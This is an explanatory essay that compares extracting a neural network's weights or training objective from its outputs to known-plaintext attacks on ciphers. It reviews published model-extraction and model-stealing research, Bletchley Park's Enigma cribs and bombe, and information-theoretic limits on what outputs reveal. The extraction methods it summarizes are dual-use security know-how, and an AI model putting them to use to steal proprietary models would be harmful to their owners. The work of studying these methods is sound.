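# Known-plaintext attacks on trained models: whether predictable outputs reveal hidden weights or training objectives

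## What would a known-plaintext attack on a trained model be?

A known-plaintext attack tries to find a cipher's secret key from matching samples of original and encrypted text that the attacker did not choose. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime decryption centre, used a similar method against the German Enigma cipher machine in the Second World War. They guessed a phrase that an encrypted message probably contained, and a correct guess could lead them to the machine's settings for the day. A trained machine-learning model also contains numbers its users cannot see, the weights set during training, and many of its outputs are easy to predict. A known-plaintext attack on a model would try to use known or predictable outputs to work out those weights or the objective that shaped them.

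### Ciphers, keys and attackers

A cipher is an algorithm that encrypts a readable message, the plaintext, into ciphertext and decrypts it back. The ciphertext is unreadable without the key, a secret value that selects one of the transformations the cipher can perform. The set of possible keys is the key space. Cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows the algorithm but not the key.

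They then rank attacks by what else the attacker has. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives the usual definitions. In a ciphertext-only attack, the analyst works from intercepted ciphertext, perhaps with some background knowledge such as the language of the message. In a known-plaintext attack, the analyst also has the plaintext for some of that ciphertext. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the analyst chooses plaintexts and sees the resulting ciphertext. In the adaptive version, each new plaintext can depend on earlier results.

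The guessed phrases used at Bletchley Park, known as cribs, do not fit neatly into this scheme. Shirey lists "some probable plaintext words" among the clues available in a ciphertext-only attack, since the analyst is only guessing that they appear. But once a crib is correct and in the right place, the analyst has a matching pair of plaintext and ciphertext, and can reason from it as in a known-plaintext attack.

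Success with chosen plaintexts does not imply success with merely known ones. The reverse implication does hold, because an attacker who can choose plaintexts can choose the ones an eavesdropper would have seen. *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Rivest's survey from the early 1990s, gives an example in which the difference between the stronger and weaker attacks is large, Rabin's digital signature scheme. For an attacker who has only the public verification key, forging a signature is provably as hard as factoring a large number. An attacker who can request signatures on specially constructed messages can factor that number and break the scheme completely.

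### Trained models

A neural network is a function that takes an input x, such as an image or a passage of text in numerical form, and computes an output f_θ(x). The symbol θ stands for a long list of numbers that determine what the function computes. These numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. Some authors use "weights" only for the multipliers and call the added constants "biases", while others use the word for both.

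The computation runs through a series of layers. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write the work of layer i as

f_i(a) = g_i(A_i·a + B_i),

where a is the list of numbers coming in, A_i is a matrix of multipliers, B_i is a list of biases and g_i is a fixed non-linear function. A common choice for g_i is ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built this way is piecewise linear. As long as the same units stay above zero, the output changes in a straight line with the input, and the slope changes only where some unit crosses zero. Most published work on recovering weights concerns networks of this kind.

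Language models operate on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the last layer produces a logit, or raw score, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the system draws the next token according to those probabilities.

Developers specify a training objective, which is a quantity to maximise or minimise, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights in small steps to improve it. For an image classifier, the objective is typically a loss that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct labels. Many language models go through a further stage in which a reward function scores their responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The finished model consists of an architecture (the number, size and type of the layers) and a set of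 weights. The reward function influences the weights during training but is not part of the finished model.

Companies often keep the finished model on their own servers. Users send it inputs, called queries, through a programming interface and receive outputs, usually for a fee.

### The comparison with a cipher

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, argue that recovering a model from its outputs is a problem of cryptanalysis in disguise. A cipher is a function E_k that maps plaintexts to ciphertexts under a key k, and a network is a function f_θ that maps inputs to outputs under weights θ. The correspondence extends to the rest of the vocabulary:

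| Cipher | Trained model |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | Architecture |
| Key | Weights |
| Key space | All possible settings of the weights |
| Plaintext | Input |
| Ciphertext | Output |
| Known-plaintext attack | Working from input-output pairs that the adversary only observes |
| Chosen-plaintext attack | Sending queries of the adversary's choice |

Rivest had drawn much the same parallel decades earlier, matching the secret key to the function a learning algorithm tries to identify and the key space to the class of possible functions. He also noted a mismatch in the top row, since codebreakers usually know the general system, whereas learners may not know even how complex the function is. According to Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, almost all earlier attacks of this kind on neural networks likewise assumed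 a known architecture. They recovered architecture and weights together for ReLU networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, did the same for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

Carlini and colleagues have in mind an adaptive chosen-plaintext attack. They argue that it would be "deeply surprising" if neural networks resisted such attacks, because cryptographers needed decades to build ciphers that do, while the builders of neural networks aim for accuracy and do not consider these attacks at all. This is a sensible presumption, but it does not prove that every network is vulnerable. Rivest reports a result by Angluin and Kharitonov that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn certain classes of functions,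 even when it may query them freely. One of these classes, constant-depth threshold circuits, closely resembles shallow neural networks. However, the proof embeds a secure cryptosystem in the function, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce anything similar.

Carlini and colleagues name three differences between breaking a cipher and extracting a model, one of which is what counts as success. A cryptographer can declare a cipher broken without learning any of the key, for instance by showing how to tell its output from random noise, but they count a model extraction attack only if it reveals at least some of the actual parameters. Rivest notes that practical codebreakers seldom aim for an approximate answer, because cipher functions normally have no good approximations. A network with slightly wrong weights, however, will often behave much like the original, so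 Carlini and colleagues measure success by how closely the two models agree and on what share of inputs.

A cipher must also be reversible so that messages can be decrypted, whereas a network typically takes a large input and returns a small output, such as an image in and a single probability out, so many inputs share one output. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a better analogue might be a message authentication code, a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. That comparison is also loose, since a good code makes it hard to find two messages with the same tag, while a classifier should give the same answer for many different pictures of a cat. This contrast with ciphers is weaker for a language model that returns all its logits, because each query then yields tens of thousands of numbers.

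They consider arithmetic the largest practical difference between ciphers and neural networks. Ciphers work in finite systems where every calculation is exact. Neural networks approximate real numbers, and the rounding errors complicate steps that would be simple with unlimited precision.

Yet real-valued arithmetic can also help an adversary. Suppose a model computes f(x) = ax + b, with a and b secret. An observer who happens to see that the input 1 gives 5 and the input 3 gives 11 can solve two equations to get a = 3 and b = 2. This is a complete known-plaintext attack on a model with two weights. Logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve, is almost as exposed when it returns its probabilities. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that exact recovery typically takes one to four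 queries per parameter. In a deep network the unknowns multiply one another across layers, and the equations become much harder to set up and solve.

### Two ways of knowing the outputs

Someone can know a model's outputs by holding input-output pairs they did not choose, such as a log of other people's conversations with a chatbot. This is the direct counterpart of a known-plaintext attack. Learning theorists study a similar situation when they compare learning from random examples with learning from queries. As Rivest recounts, Angluin showed that a learner can identify an unknown finite automaton (a simple machine that accepts or rejects strings) exactly, with a manageable number of questions, if it can query the automaton and submit guesses for correction. Learning an automaton from random examples is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Rivest adds that researchers normally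 expect exact identification when the learner can experiment, but settle for an approximation when the examples arrive at random.

The phrase can also mean predicting a model's output before seeing it, such as expecting a competent language model to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Such a prediction resembles a crib, an Enigma codebreaker's guess at the plaintext of a message. But the codebreaker already had the ciphertext, which the secret key had helped to produce. Someone predicting a model's answer has only the input and a guess, neither of which came from the secret weights. Only the real output provides evidence about the weights, and it does little to distinguish one set of weights from another if nearly every model would have given the same answer.

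The literature has no settled name for either version of the question. Cryptographers call their work cryptanalytic extraction. It dates from the 2020 paper, although *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the underlying problem to work by Baum in 1991. Security researchers use the terms model extraction and model stealing. Inverse reinforcement learning, a separate field, infers a reward function from behaviour that is assumed to pursue it. In work on neural networks, "known-plaintext attack" may instead mean an attack carried out by a network. The network in *Learning the Enigma with Recurrent Neural Networks* learns to decrypt Enigma messages and runs known-plaintext attacks on two simpler ciphers, Vigenère and Autokey.

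### Kinds of output and kinds of goal

How much a pair can reveal depends first of all on what the model returns. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels of access for a classifier:

- the most likely label alone
- that label with its confidence score
- the few highest-scoring labels with their scores
- the scores for all labels
- the raw logits

Chen and colleagues note that the raw output leaks the most information and the bare label the least. Even converting logits to a full set of probabilities loses some information, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues' overview of the field indicates that cryptographic work has concentrated on raw outputs and bare labels. Chen and colleagues extended weight recovery to cases where the adversary sees only scores. For a language model, plain text is roughly equivalent to bare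 labels, one per token, except that the system may have drawn each token at random instead of taking the most likely one.

Adversaries may also have different aims. The most modest is to copy a model's behaviour, often through distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey, distinguishes this from stealing exact properties such as weights. Much of the research on "stealing" models is about copying behaviour. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) counts 97 papers that introduce methods for doing so, 47 of them aimed at image classifiers. A good copy can have different weights from the original and disagree with it on some inputs. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing-image classifier on its answers, using the same initial weights and data order as the original. Agreement with the original still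 reached only 93.7% on test images and 65.7% on random noise.

Recovering the weights is more demanding, and it also recovers the model's behaviour. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing any output, so no set of input-output pairs could reveal the difference. The realistic aim is therefore a functionally equivalent model, one that gives the same output on every input.

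Recovering the training objective is a separate problem, which the comparison with a cipher does not cover. Carlini and colleagues state that their results do not depend on how anyone arrived at the function, by training or otherwise. Zhao and colleagues describe a method by Wang and Gong that recovers part of an objective. It applies to objectives that add a penalty R, often on large weights, to a loss L. A secret number λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the end of successful training, the gradients of the loss and the weighted penalty cancel, so that ∇L(θ) + λ∇R(θ) = 0, and anyone who can evaluate both gradients can solve for λ. The method generally requires the architecture and the weights, and it yields one number in a formula whose form the adversary already knows. An outsider trying to recover a language model's reward function may know neither the form nor the weights and has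 only the model's behaviour to reason from.

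## How did guessed phrases reveal Enigma settings?

Enigma was a portable cipher machine that looked much like a typewriter. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through the machine's wiring and lit a lamp under the letter that would replace the typed one. Someone with an identical machine, set up the same way, could type in the ciphertext and read the original letters off the lamps. German forces changed this setup, which served as the secret key, at least daily, and Bletchley Park had to find it again each time.

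### The machine and its settings

The current from the keyboard first passed through a plugboard, a panel of 26 sockets on which cables swapped letters in pairs. Wartime operators usually plugged in ten cables, which swapped twenty letters and left six unchanged. The current then passed through three rotors, wheels with 26 contacts on each side and fixed wiring between them. The right-hand rotor turned one step at every key press and occasionally advanced its neighbour by a step, so the machine used a different substitution for each letter of a message. A reflector at the far end joined the 26 contacts in 13 pairs and sent the current back through the rotors and plugboard to a lamp.

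The reflector had two effects that mattered to codebreakers. If a setting turned E into A, it also turned A into E, so the same setup could both encipher and decipher. And no letter could turn into itself, because the current always came back along a different wire from the one it went out on.

Army and air force operators chose three rotors from a box of five and placed them in a set order, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 rotor orders. Three rotors with 26 positions each give 26³ = 17,576 starting positions. The number of ways to plug in ten cables is

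26! / (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) = 150,738,274,937,250,

or about 151 trillion. (The divisors remove the order of the six unplugged letters, the order of the cables, and the difference between a cable's two ends.) Multiplying the three numbers gives about 1.59 × 10²⁰ settings.

Published totals vary. Carter's *The Turing Bombe* gives 1.58 × 10²⁰ because it rounds the number of plugboard settings down to 150 trillion. *Action This Day*, Weinbaum's master's thesis on the mathematics of Enigma, gives 1.07 × 10²³ because it also counts the ring settings, which fix the points at which one rotor pushes the next and multiply the total by 26² = 676. The codebreakers left the rings until last, so the smaller total better measures what they faced at the start. The navy's box held eight rotors, which raised the number of rotor orders to 336 and the total to about 8.9 × 10²⁰.

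Nearly all of this comes from the plugboard. Without it there would be only 60 × 17,576 = 1,054,560 settings, few enough for a machine to try them all.

### Placing a crib

A crib was useful only if the codebreakers knew which letters of ciphertext it matched. The rule that no letter becomes itself helped them find the place. One German outpost in North Africa regularly reported "Keine besonderen Ereignisse", meaning "nothing to report". Suppose a codebreaker expects this phrase somewhere in a stretch of 31 letters and tries it from the third letter, then from the fourth:

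```
OHJYPDOMQNJCOSGAWHLEIHYSOPJSMNU
  KEINEBESONDERENEREIGNISSE
   KEINEBESONDERENEREIGNISSE
```

The upper placement is impossible because an E in the phrase falls under an E in the ciphertext, and the next letter, I, falls under an I. The lower placement has no such clash. The 25-letter phrase could start in seven places, and clashes rule out all except the fourth. This example is lucky, since a phrase of this length has about a 38% chance of avoiding a clash at a random wrong place. Several placements often survived, and each had to be tested separately. Longer phrases were easier to place because wrong placements were more likely to produce a clash.

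### Going round a loop

Turing (1999), in *Turing’s Treatise on Enigma*, works through the next step with a real phrase. Alan Turing, a Cambridge mathematician, wrote this manual at Bletchley Park during the war, and its editors published it decades later. His crib reads "keine Zusätze zum Vorbericht", roughly "no additions to the preliminary report", with Q standing for CH:

```
cipher  DAEDAQOZSIQMMKBILGMPWHAIV
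crib    KEINEZUSAETZEZUMVORBERIQT
```

Each column says that the machine turned one letter into the other at that position in the message. At position 2, for example, it swapped E and A. Turing drew these facts as a picture, with a line between E and A marked 2, another between E and I marked 3, and so on. Bletchley called such a picture a menu. In this one several paths lead from E back to E:

| Positions used | Path |
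|---|---|
| 2, 5 | E → A → E |
| 3, 10 | E → I → E |
| 2, 23, 3 | E → A → I → E |
| 2, 9, 8, 6, 24, 3 | E → A → S → Z → Q → I → E |
| 13, 12, 8, 9, 5 | E → M → Z → S → A → E |

The picture leaves out positions 16 to 19. In a message of 25 letters, the right-hand rotor will almost certainly move the middle one forward a step, but the codebreakers did not know where. Turing dealt with this by trying five assumptions in turn, each placing the step within a different stretch of the crib, and dropping the four letter pairs that each assumption left in doubt.

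The loops matter because the plugboard cancels out of them. Write P for the plugboard's swap and R₂ for what the rotors and reflector together do at position 2. A letter goes through the plugboard, the rotors and reflector, and the plugboard again. Since E becomes A at position 2,

P(R₂(P(E))) = A.

Applying P to both sides undoes the last swap and leaves R₂(P(E)) = P(A). In the same way, position 5 gives R₅(P(A)) = P(E). Putting the two together,

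R₅(R₂(P(E))) = P(E).

P(E) is the letter connected to E by a plugboard cable, or E itself if it has no cable. The equation holds only if passing that letter through the rotors at position 2 and then at position 5 gives the same letter back. R₂ and R₅ are known for any rotor order and starting position, so a codebreaker can check whether any of the 26 letters meets this condition. If none does, that combination of rotor order and starting position is wrong, regardless of how the other plugboard cables are connected.

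Turing's list of substitutions for the correct rotor position shows how quickly the loops narrow down E's possible partners. Suppose a cable joins E to X. At position 2 the rotors turn X into N, so A's partner would have to be N. At position 5 they turn N into W, so E's partner would have to be W as well as X, which is impossible. Testing all 26 letters this way on the loop 2, 5 leaves ten possible partners for E: C, E, G, H, J, L, R, V, Y and Z. Of these, only J, L and Y pass the loop 3, 10. The loop 2, 23, 3 turns J into I and Y into T but brings L back to L, so E's partner is L. Turing's two longer loops are consistent with this.

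At a wrong rotor position, a given letter returns to itself around a loop only by chance, about one time in 26, and it rarely does so on several loops at once.

### The bombe

The bombe was an electromechanical machine that ran this test at every rotor position. Carter describes a standard model with 36 sets of three drums, each set copying the wiring of an Enigma's rotors. Unlike a real Enigma, these copies had separate inputs and outputs, so operators could cable them together in the pattern of a menu. The drums then turned in step through all 17,576 positions.

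Turing first planned to assume one partner for the central letter, such as K for E, and search all the positions for those where every loop led back to K. Testing 26 partners one at a time would have taken too long, so engineers began designing a circuit to test them all at once. Before they finished, Turing found a mathematical solution, which was to connect the end of each loop back to its beginning. If assuming that E's partner is X implies that it is W, the current then continues from W, and then from whatever W implies.

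Drawing further conclusions from an assumption already known to be false is still useful because every step in the circuit works in both directions. At the correct rotor position, a false partner can therefore lead only to other false partners. In Turing's example, current put in at X reaches all 25 wrong partners of E but never reaches L, the correct one. At a wrong position, the current usually spreads to all 26 wires because nothing keeps any of them separate. E then has no possible partner, so the position cannot be right. The bombe moved on whenever all 26 wires were live and stopped otherwise. It could only rule out settings that contradicted the crib, so people had to examine the rest.

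A bombe took about 18 minutes to run through all positions and could test three rotor orders at once. One machine therefore needed about six hours of running time to test all 60 orders, plus time for setup and dealing with stops. Repeating those six hours for every possible plugboard setting would have taken about a hundred billion years.

The first bombe, delivered in March 1940, was a disappointment. Sale's *Enigma and the Bombe* explains that most real cribs gave menus with too few loops, so the machine stopped far too often. Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, found a remedy in the symmetry of the plugboard. A cable that swaps E with R also swaps R with E, so deducing one letter's partner also gives the partner's own pairing. Welchman's diagonal board was a 26 × 26 grid of terminals, with a row for each letter and a column for each possible partner. A wire joined each pair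 of equivalent terminals, such as the one in row E, column R and the one in row R, column E.

These wires let the current reach parts of the menu that the loops did not use. In the example above, the false assumption that E goes with X implied that A goes with N. The diagonal board adds the converse, that N goes with A. N is not on any loop but at the end of a branch that runs through D and K to Z, so this conclusion can travel back along the branch and produce further contradictions at Z. According to Carter, the early bombe needed menus with at least three loops, whereas the improved one could work with a single loop and sometimes with none. The German designers could have avoided this weakness by not using two-way cables, which Copeland, in *Enigma*, calls "a fatal simplification".

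### False stops

Some wrong settings passed the test by chance. Turing estimated how many to expect so that codebreakers could judge whether a menu was worth running. There are 26³ rotor positions and 26 possible partners for the central letter, which makes 26⁴ combinations. About one combination in 26 satisfies each independent loop, so roughly 26⁴⁻ᶜ remain after c loops. The diagonal board reduces this further, multiplying it by a factor that depends on the number of letters in the menu. Turing put this factor at about 0.0018 for 12 letters.

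| Loops | Without the diagonal board | With it, 12-letter menu | The same over 60 rotor orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 456,976 | 820 | 49,200 |
| 1 | 17,576 | 31 | 1,860 |
| 2 | 676 | 1.2 | 72 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.04 | 2.4 |

The first two columns of figures show false stops per rotor order. Turing thought it "hardly feasible" to run cribs that gave more than five stops per rotor order, because checking the stops took so much work. By that standard, a 12-letter menu needed two loops. The menu from the "keine Zusätze" crib has five loops and 13 letters in its main group, and the formula predicts less than one false stop in 50,000 runs.

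Weinbaum shows that Turing's formula does not exactly count the bombe's stops. Turing counted cases in which one possible partner stays cut off from all the others. The formula misses other stops, such as those where the 26 wires fell into two separate groups of 13. It also counts three stops where the machine made one if three partners are each cut off at the same position. The top row of the table shows how large this overcount can be, since a run had only 17,576 positions to stop at.

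The formula also ignores the length of the loops. With one loop of even length and no diagonal board, current can never reach all 26 wires, so the bombe would stop at every position. With one loop of length five, Weinbaum's simulation gave about 16,225 stops. When he simulated mixed menus without the diagonal board, he found about 17,004 stops for one loop and about 30 for three, compared with 17,576 and 26 from Turing's formula. He leaves the corrected calculation with the diagonal board to future work, so the 12-letter figures are still approximations. Errors of this size would hardly have mattered for deciding which menus to run, because a menu with one loop fewer gave about 26 times as many stops.

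A typical wartime menu produced about four false stops per rotor order, according to Carter. The bombe operators, from the Women's Royal Naval Service, checked each stop on a simpler machine that worked like an Enigma with no plugboard and with rotors that did not advance. A stop gave them a rotor order, a rotor position and a plugboard partner for one letter. They set the rotors for each position of the menu in turn, worked out the partners of the other letters and looked for conflicts. If both A and V had to be plugged to G, the stop was false. The bombe itself missed some of these conflicts. Turing describes a stop at which both Z and W would have had to be plugged to L, which the bombe did not detect because L was not in the menu and the current could not flow any further from there.

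Carter gives a complete example that operators originally used for training. The crib, or guessed text, was WETTERVORHERSAGE ("weather forecast"), and 13 of its 16 letters went into the menu. On the correct rotor order, a rebuilt bombe stopped twice. One stop was false, and the other gave the rotor position and showed that a cable joined G and Q. The checking machine then produced seven more cabled pairs, and the three letters left out of the menu supplied the last two of the ten.

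The codebreakers still had to find the ring settings. They kept deciphering past the end of the crib until the text turned to nonsense, which meant a rotor had moved in the wrong place. They then adjusted the ring until the text continued in readable German.

### Where the cribs came from and how they failed

Many of the guessed phrases came from military routine. Operators testing their radios sent a message beginning "das ist ein Abstimmspruch", or "this is a tuning message". The second part of a long message opened with FORT, short for the German word for "continuation", followed by the time of the first part, given twice. Weather stations sent reports at fixed hours in much the same words.

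The navy was more careful, and at first Bletchley had almost no naval cribs. Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* identifies two main sources of later cribs. Some German units had no Enigma, so the navy sent certain messages twice, once on Enigma and once in a simpler hand cipher used by the dockyards. When codebreakers solved the dockyard version, they had the plaintext of the Enigma one. U-boats also sent short weather reports, which they condensed with a codebook and then enciphered on Enigma. The reports reappeared in German weather broadcasts in another cipher that Bletchley could read. With a captured copy of the codebook, the codebreakers could reconstruct the exact text a U-boat's operator had typed into Enigma.

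When the British had no crib, they could sometimes create one. The Royal Air Force laid mines in a shipping lane, and the Germans then had to announce that they had cleared it, often in both the dockyard cipher and Enigma. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park called this gardening. It was close to a chosen-plaintext attack because the British caused the message to be sent, though they had little control over its wording. Any wording would do, as long as they could find out what it was.

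A wrong guess usually wasted the run. If the phrase was not in the message, or was there in a slightly different form, the true setting would normally contradict the menu, so the bombe would pass over it and any stops would be false. The same happened when the phrase was right but the codebreakers had put it in the wrong place or misjudged where the middle rotor moved. An unsuccessful run did not show which of these mistakes they had made.

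The worst failure came on 1 February 1942, when the U-boats in the Atlantic and Mediterranean began to use an Enigma with a fourth rotor. Bletchley had worked out that rotor's wiring two months earlier. But the U-boats now had their own key, which Bletchley called Shark, and a new edition of the weather codebook had replaced the one the codebreakers held. Erskine attributes the disaster to the three changes together, but stresses the new codebook: "Without cribs, the bombes were useless." Bletchley could not read Shark for more than ten months.

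On 30 October 1942, British sailors took the new codebook from a sinking submarine, U-559. It gave the codebreakers cribs again, and after hundreds of bombe runs they discovered that U-boats sent their weather reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, where the machine behaved like the old three-rotor model. A search through 60 rotor orders therefore took about 17 hours of bombe time instead of 442. Bletchley was reading Shark by 13 December. When a third edition of the codebook came into use in March 1943, the codebreakers lost these cribs. This time they could use the short reports that U-boats sent on sighting a convoy instead, and they were reading Shark again within nine days.

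### Five conditions

The method depended on five things, and trained models may or may not share them.

1. The codebreakers knew the machine. Marian Rejewski, a Polish mathematician, had worked out the rotor wiring before the war, and Poland gave Britain a machine with five rotors in August 1939. The British obtained the three extra naval rotors during 1940. That was not enough by itself, since Erskine notes that they held all eight rotors and still could not read naval messages.

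2. The key came from a finite list. A rotor sat in one of 26 positions and never between two of them, so a machine could try every position and be sure of having missed none. The list was also short enough, in principle, for a crib of about fifteen letters to pick out a single setting.

3. They could test one part of the key without knowing the rest. The loops separated about a million rotor settings from 151 trillion plugboards, and the ring settings could wait until the end.

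4. A wrong setting failed outright. One contradiction was enough to reject it, and the codebreakers never had to ask whether it was nearly right. This held only as long as the crib was reliable. For doubtful material Turing mentions plans for a "majority vote" device that would reject a setting only after, say, three contradictions.

5. Many messages shared one key. The wartime report *Mediterranean Enigma* puts German naval traffic in the Mediterranean, Aegean and Black Sea at about 250 messages a day, most of them on a single Enigma key. The plugboard there changed daily, but the rotors and rings usually stayed the same for two days. A correct guess about one message could therefore open a day's traffic, and it made the next day's search much shorter.

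## How much does a predictable output reveal?

Someone who can predict a model's output with certainty, without having the weights, learns nothing about the weights by seeing that output. The same reasoning applies to Enigma. A crib was a guess at the plaintext, and the codebreakers' evidence about the key came from the ciphertext, which they could not predict. If every setting of the machine had turned WETTERVORHERSAGE into the same sixteen letters, they would have learned nothing about the key by intercepting those letters.

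### Uncertainty about a key

The mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), showed how to measure this. His measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

An outcome that is certain has zero entropy, a fair coin toss has one bit, and a choice among n equally likely options has log₂ n bits. If an answer has two possible values and an observer is 99% confident of one, its entropy is about 0.08 bits. Information is a reduction in entropy. In an example from *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), answers that narrow 1,000 equally likely models down to 20 provide log₂(1000/20), or about 5.64 bits.

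Shannon used the term key equivocation for the uncertainty about the key that remains after an interception. He calculated it for a cipher that shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, which has 26 keys. His sample text began with CREAS, from the middle of the word "increases", and he used English letter frequencies to work out how likely each key was as more letters arrived. Converted from his decimal digits to bits, the results were:

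| Letters intercepted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key equivocation (bits) | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

After four letters, only two readings remained, CREA and PERN, and the wrong one, PERN, had a probability of 63%. The fifth letter ruled it out, because PERNF is not plausible English.

In *Cryptography*, Stinson (1995) calls wrong keys that still give a sensible message "spurious keys". For example, the ciphertext WNAJW becomes "river" under one shift and "arena" under another. *Cryptography* defines the unicity distance as the length of ciphertext at which the expected number of spurious keys falls to zero.

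Shannon's estimate of this distance starts from an identity. The key K and the message M together determine the ciphertext E, while the key and the ciphertext together determine the message. Both pairs therefore contain the same total uncertainty, and it follows that

H(K|E) = H(K) + H(M) − H(E),

where H(K|E) is the key equivocation. In an ordinary language H(M) grows more slowly with length than H(E), because many strings of letters are not sensible text. The difference per letter is the redundancy, D. The equivocation falls by about D bits with each letter and reaches zero after roughly H(K)/D letters.

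For a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, H(K) is log₂ 26!, or about 88 bits. Shannon put the redundancy of English at about 2.3 bits per letter, and dividing 88 by 2.3 gives 38 letters. However, a message that short does not contain the whole alphabet, so it uses only part of the key. Correcting for this, Shannon got about 27 letters, and experience with such ciphers put the figure between 20 and 30.

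With a correct crib, the analyst knows the message, so H(M) is zero. The identity becomes H(K|E) = H(K) − H(E), so the amount the analyst learns about the key equals H(E), the unpredictability of the ciphertext.

*The Enigma* (Pommerening, 1999) attributes 47 bits of the Enigma key to the plugboard. The 60 rotor orders add 5.9 bits and the 17,576 rotor positions add 14.1, for a total of about 67 without the ring settings. Enigma never encrypts a letter as itself, so each known letter has 25 possible replacements and provides at most log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. At that rate, 15 known letters could in principle be enough to determine the key.

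Counting spurious keys, the wrong settings that still fit the crib, gives the same answer. Each letter of the crib should eliminate about 24 of every 25 wrong settings. With 1.59 × 10²⁰ settings to start from, about four wrong ones should survive a 14-letter crib, and an average of 0.2 should survive a 15-letter crib. In practice the crib might have to be longer, because it does not test cables between letters that appear in neither the crib nor its ciphertext. Without a crib, the estimate would be 29 letters of ciphertext, assuming that German is as redundant as Shannon's English.

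### What one output reveals

The corresponding formula for a model with unknown weights θ, which receives an input x and returns an output Y, is

I(θ;Y|x) = H(Y|x) − H(Y|x,θ).

The left-hand side is the average number of bits that the output provides about the weights. H(Y|x) is the observer's uncertainty about the output before seeing it. H(Y|x,θ) is the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew the weights, because the output is partly random. This term is zero for a model that always gives the same output for the same input.

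In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues use this formula to choose which examples to label next. The best examples are those for which each parameter setting that is still possible gives a confident answer, but the answers disagree most. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which uses the method to choose galaxies for labelling, calls this "confident disagreement".

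Suppose an observer knows that a model is one of eight candidates, all equally likely. The observer's uncertainty about the model is then log₂ 8 = 3 bits. What one output reveals depends on how the eight would answer:

| How the eight models would answer | Uncertainty about the output | Part due to random choice | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give the same answer | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
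| Seven give one answer, one gives another | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 bits |
| Four give one answer, four give another | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| All give different answers | 3 | 0 | 3 bits |
| Each picks heads or tails at random | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The top row shows the perfectly predictable output. All eight candidate models give the same answer, so even a thousand such questions would eliminate none of them. When the models split four and four, either answer eliminates half of them. When all eight give different answers, a single answer identifies the model.

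The bottom row shows why an unpredictable output is not always informative either. Nobody can predict whether the answer will be heads or tails, but that uncertainty has nothing to do with which model is answering. Houlsby and colleagues criticise an earlier method that uses only the first term of the formula because, in classification problems, it can keep choosing inputs with noisy answers and learn little from them. Similarly, when a language model draws its tokens at random, some of the surprise in its text comes from the random sampling.

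### A minimum number of outputs

The amount of information in each token sets a lower limit on how much output it takes to recover a whole model. A network that stores one million weights as 16-bit numbers has up to 16 million bits to discover. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. If all settings of the weights are equally likely at the start, recovering them takes at least about a million tokens, roughly one per weight.

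Even that number assumes that the observer cannot predict the tokens at all and that the weights fully determine them. Ordinary text meets neither condition. If each token carried a tenth of a bit about the weights, the minimum would be 160 million tokens.

The limit holds even when each query depends on the earlier answers. *The Query Channel* (2026), a paper on explaining models' decisions by hiding parts of their inputs, proves that T such queries convey at most T times the information that one query can carry. An adversary may have fewer than 16 million bits to learn, however, because training makes some settings of the weights much more likely than others, and different settings can compute the same function.

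The Enigma count and the model count are lower bounds on the evidence that could settle the question. They don't show how to get from the evidence to the answer or how long that would take. Shannon treated the amount of evidence needed and the work of finding the solution as separate problems. Two ciphers with keys of the same size may both have a unique solution after the same number of letters, yet one may take far more work to solve. In the letter-replacement cipher, 30 letters usually determine the message, but a machine that tried one key every microsecond would need trillions of years to find it. People can still solve such puzzles because they can test a guess about one letter without knowing the rest of the key.

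### Expected answers with unexpected details

People can predict a model's answer without being able to predict its details. Almost everyone expects a competent language model to name Paris as the capital of France, but few could say in advance that a particular model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.94 rather than 0.95, or list the capitals it gets wrong. If such details differ from model to model, predictable answers might still reveal a good deal about a model.

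Predictable outputs can reveal which model produced them if the observer sees enough of what the system returns, all of which counts as the output Y in the formula. Suppose that all eight candidate models prefer "Paris", with probabilities of 0.91, 0.92 and so on up to 0.98. An observer learns nothing from the preferred answer alone, but seeing its probability to two decimal places provides all 3 bits needed to identify the model.

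If the system instead shows only one randomly drawn answer, the observer learns less than a hundredth of a bit on average. Repeating the question helps slowly. After 800 draws, the observer's estimate of the probability would still typically be off by about one percentage point, which is the difference between one candidate and the next.

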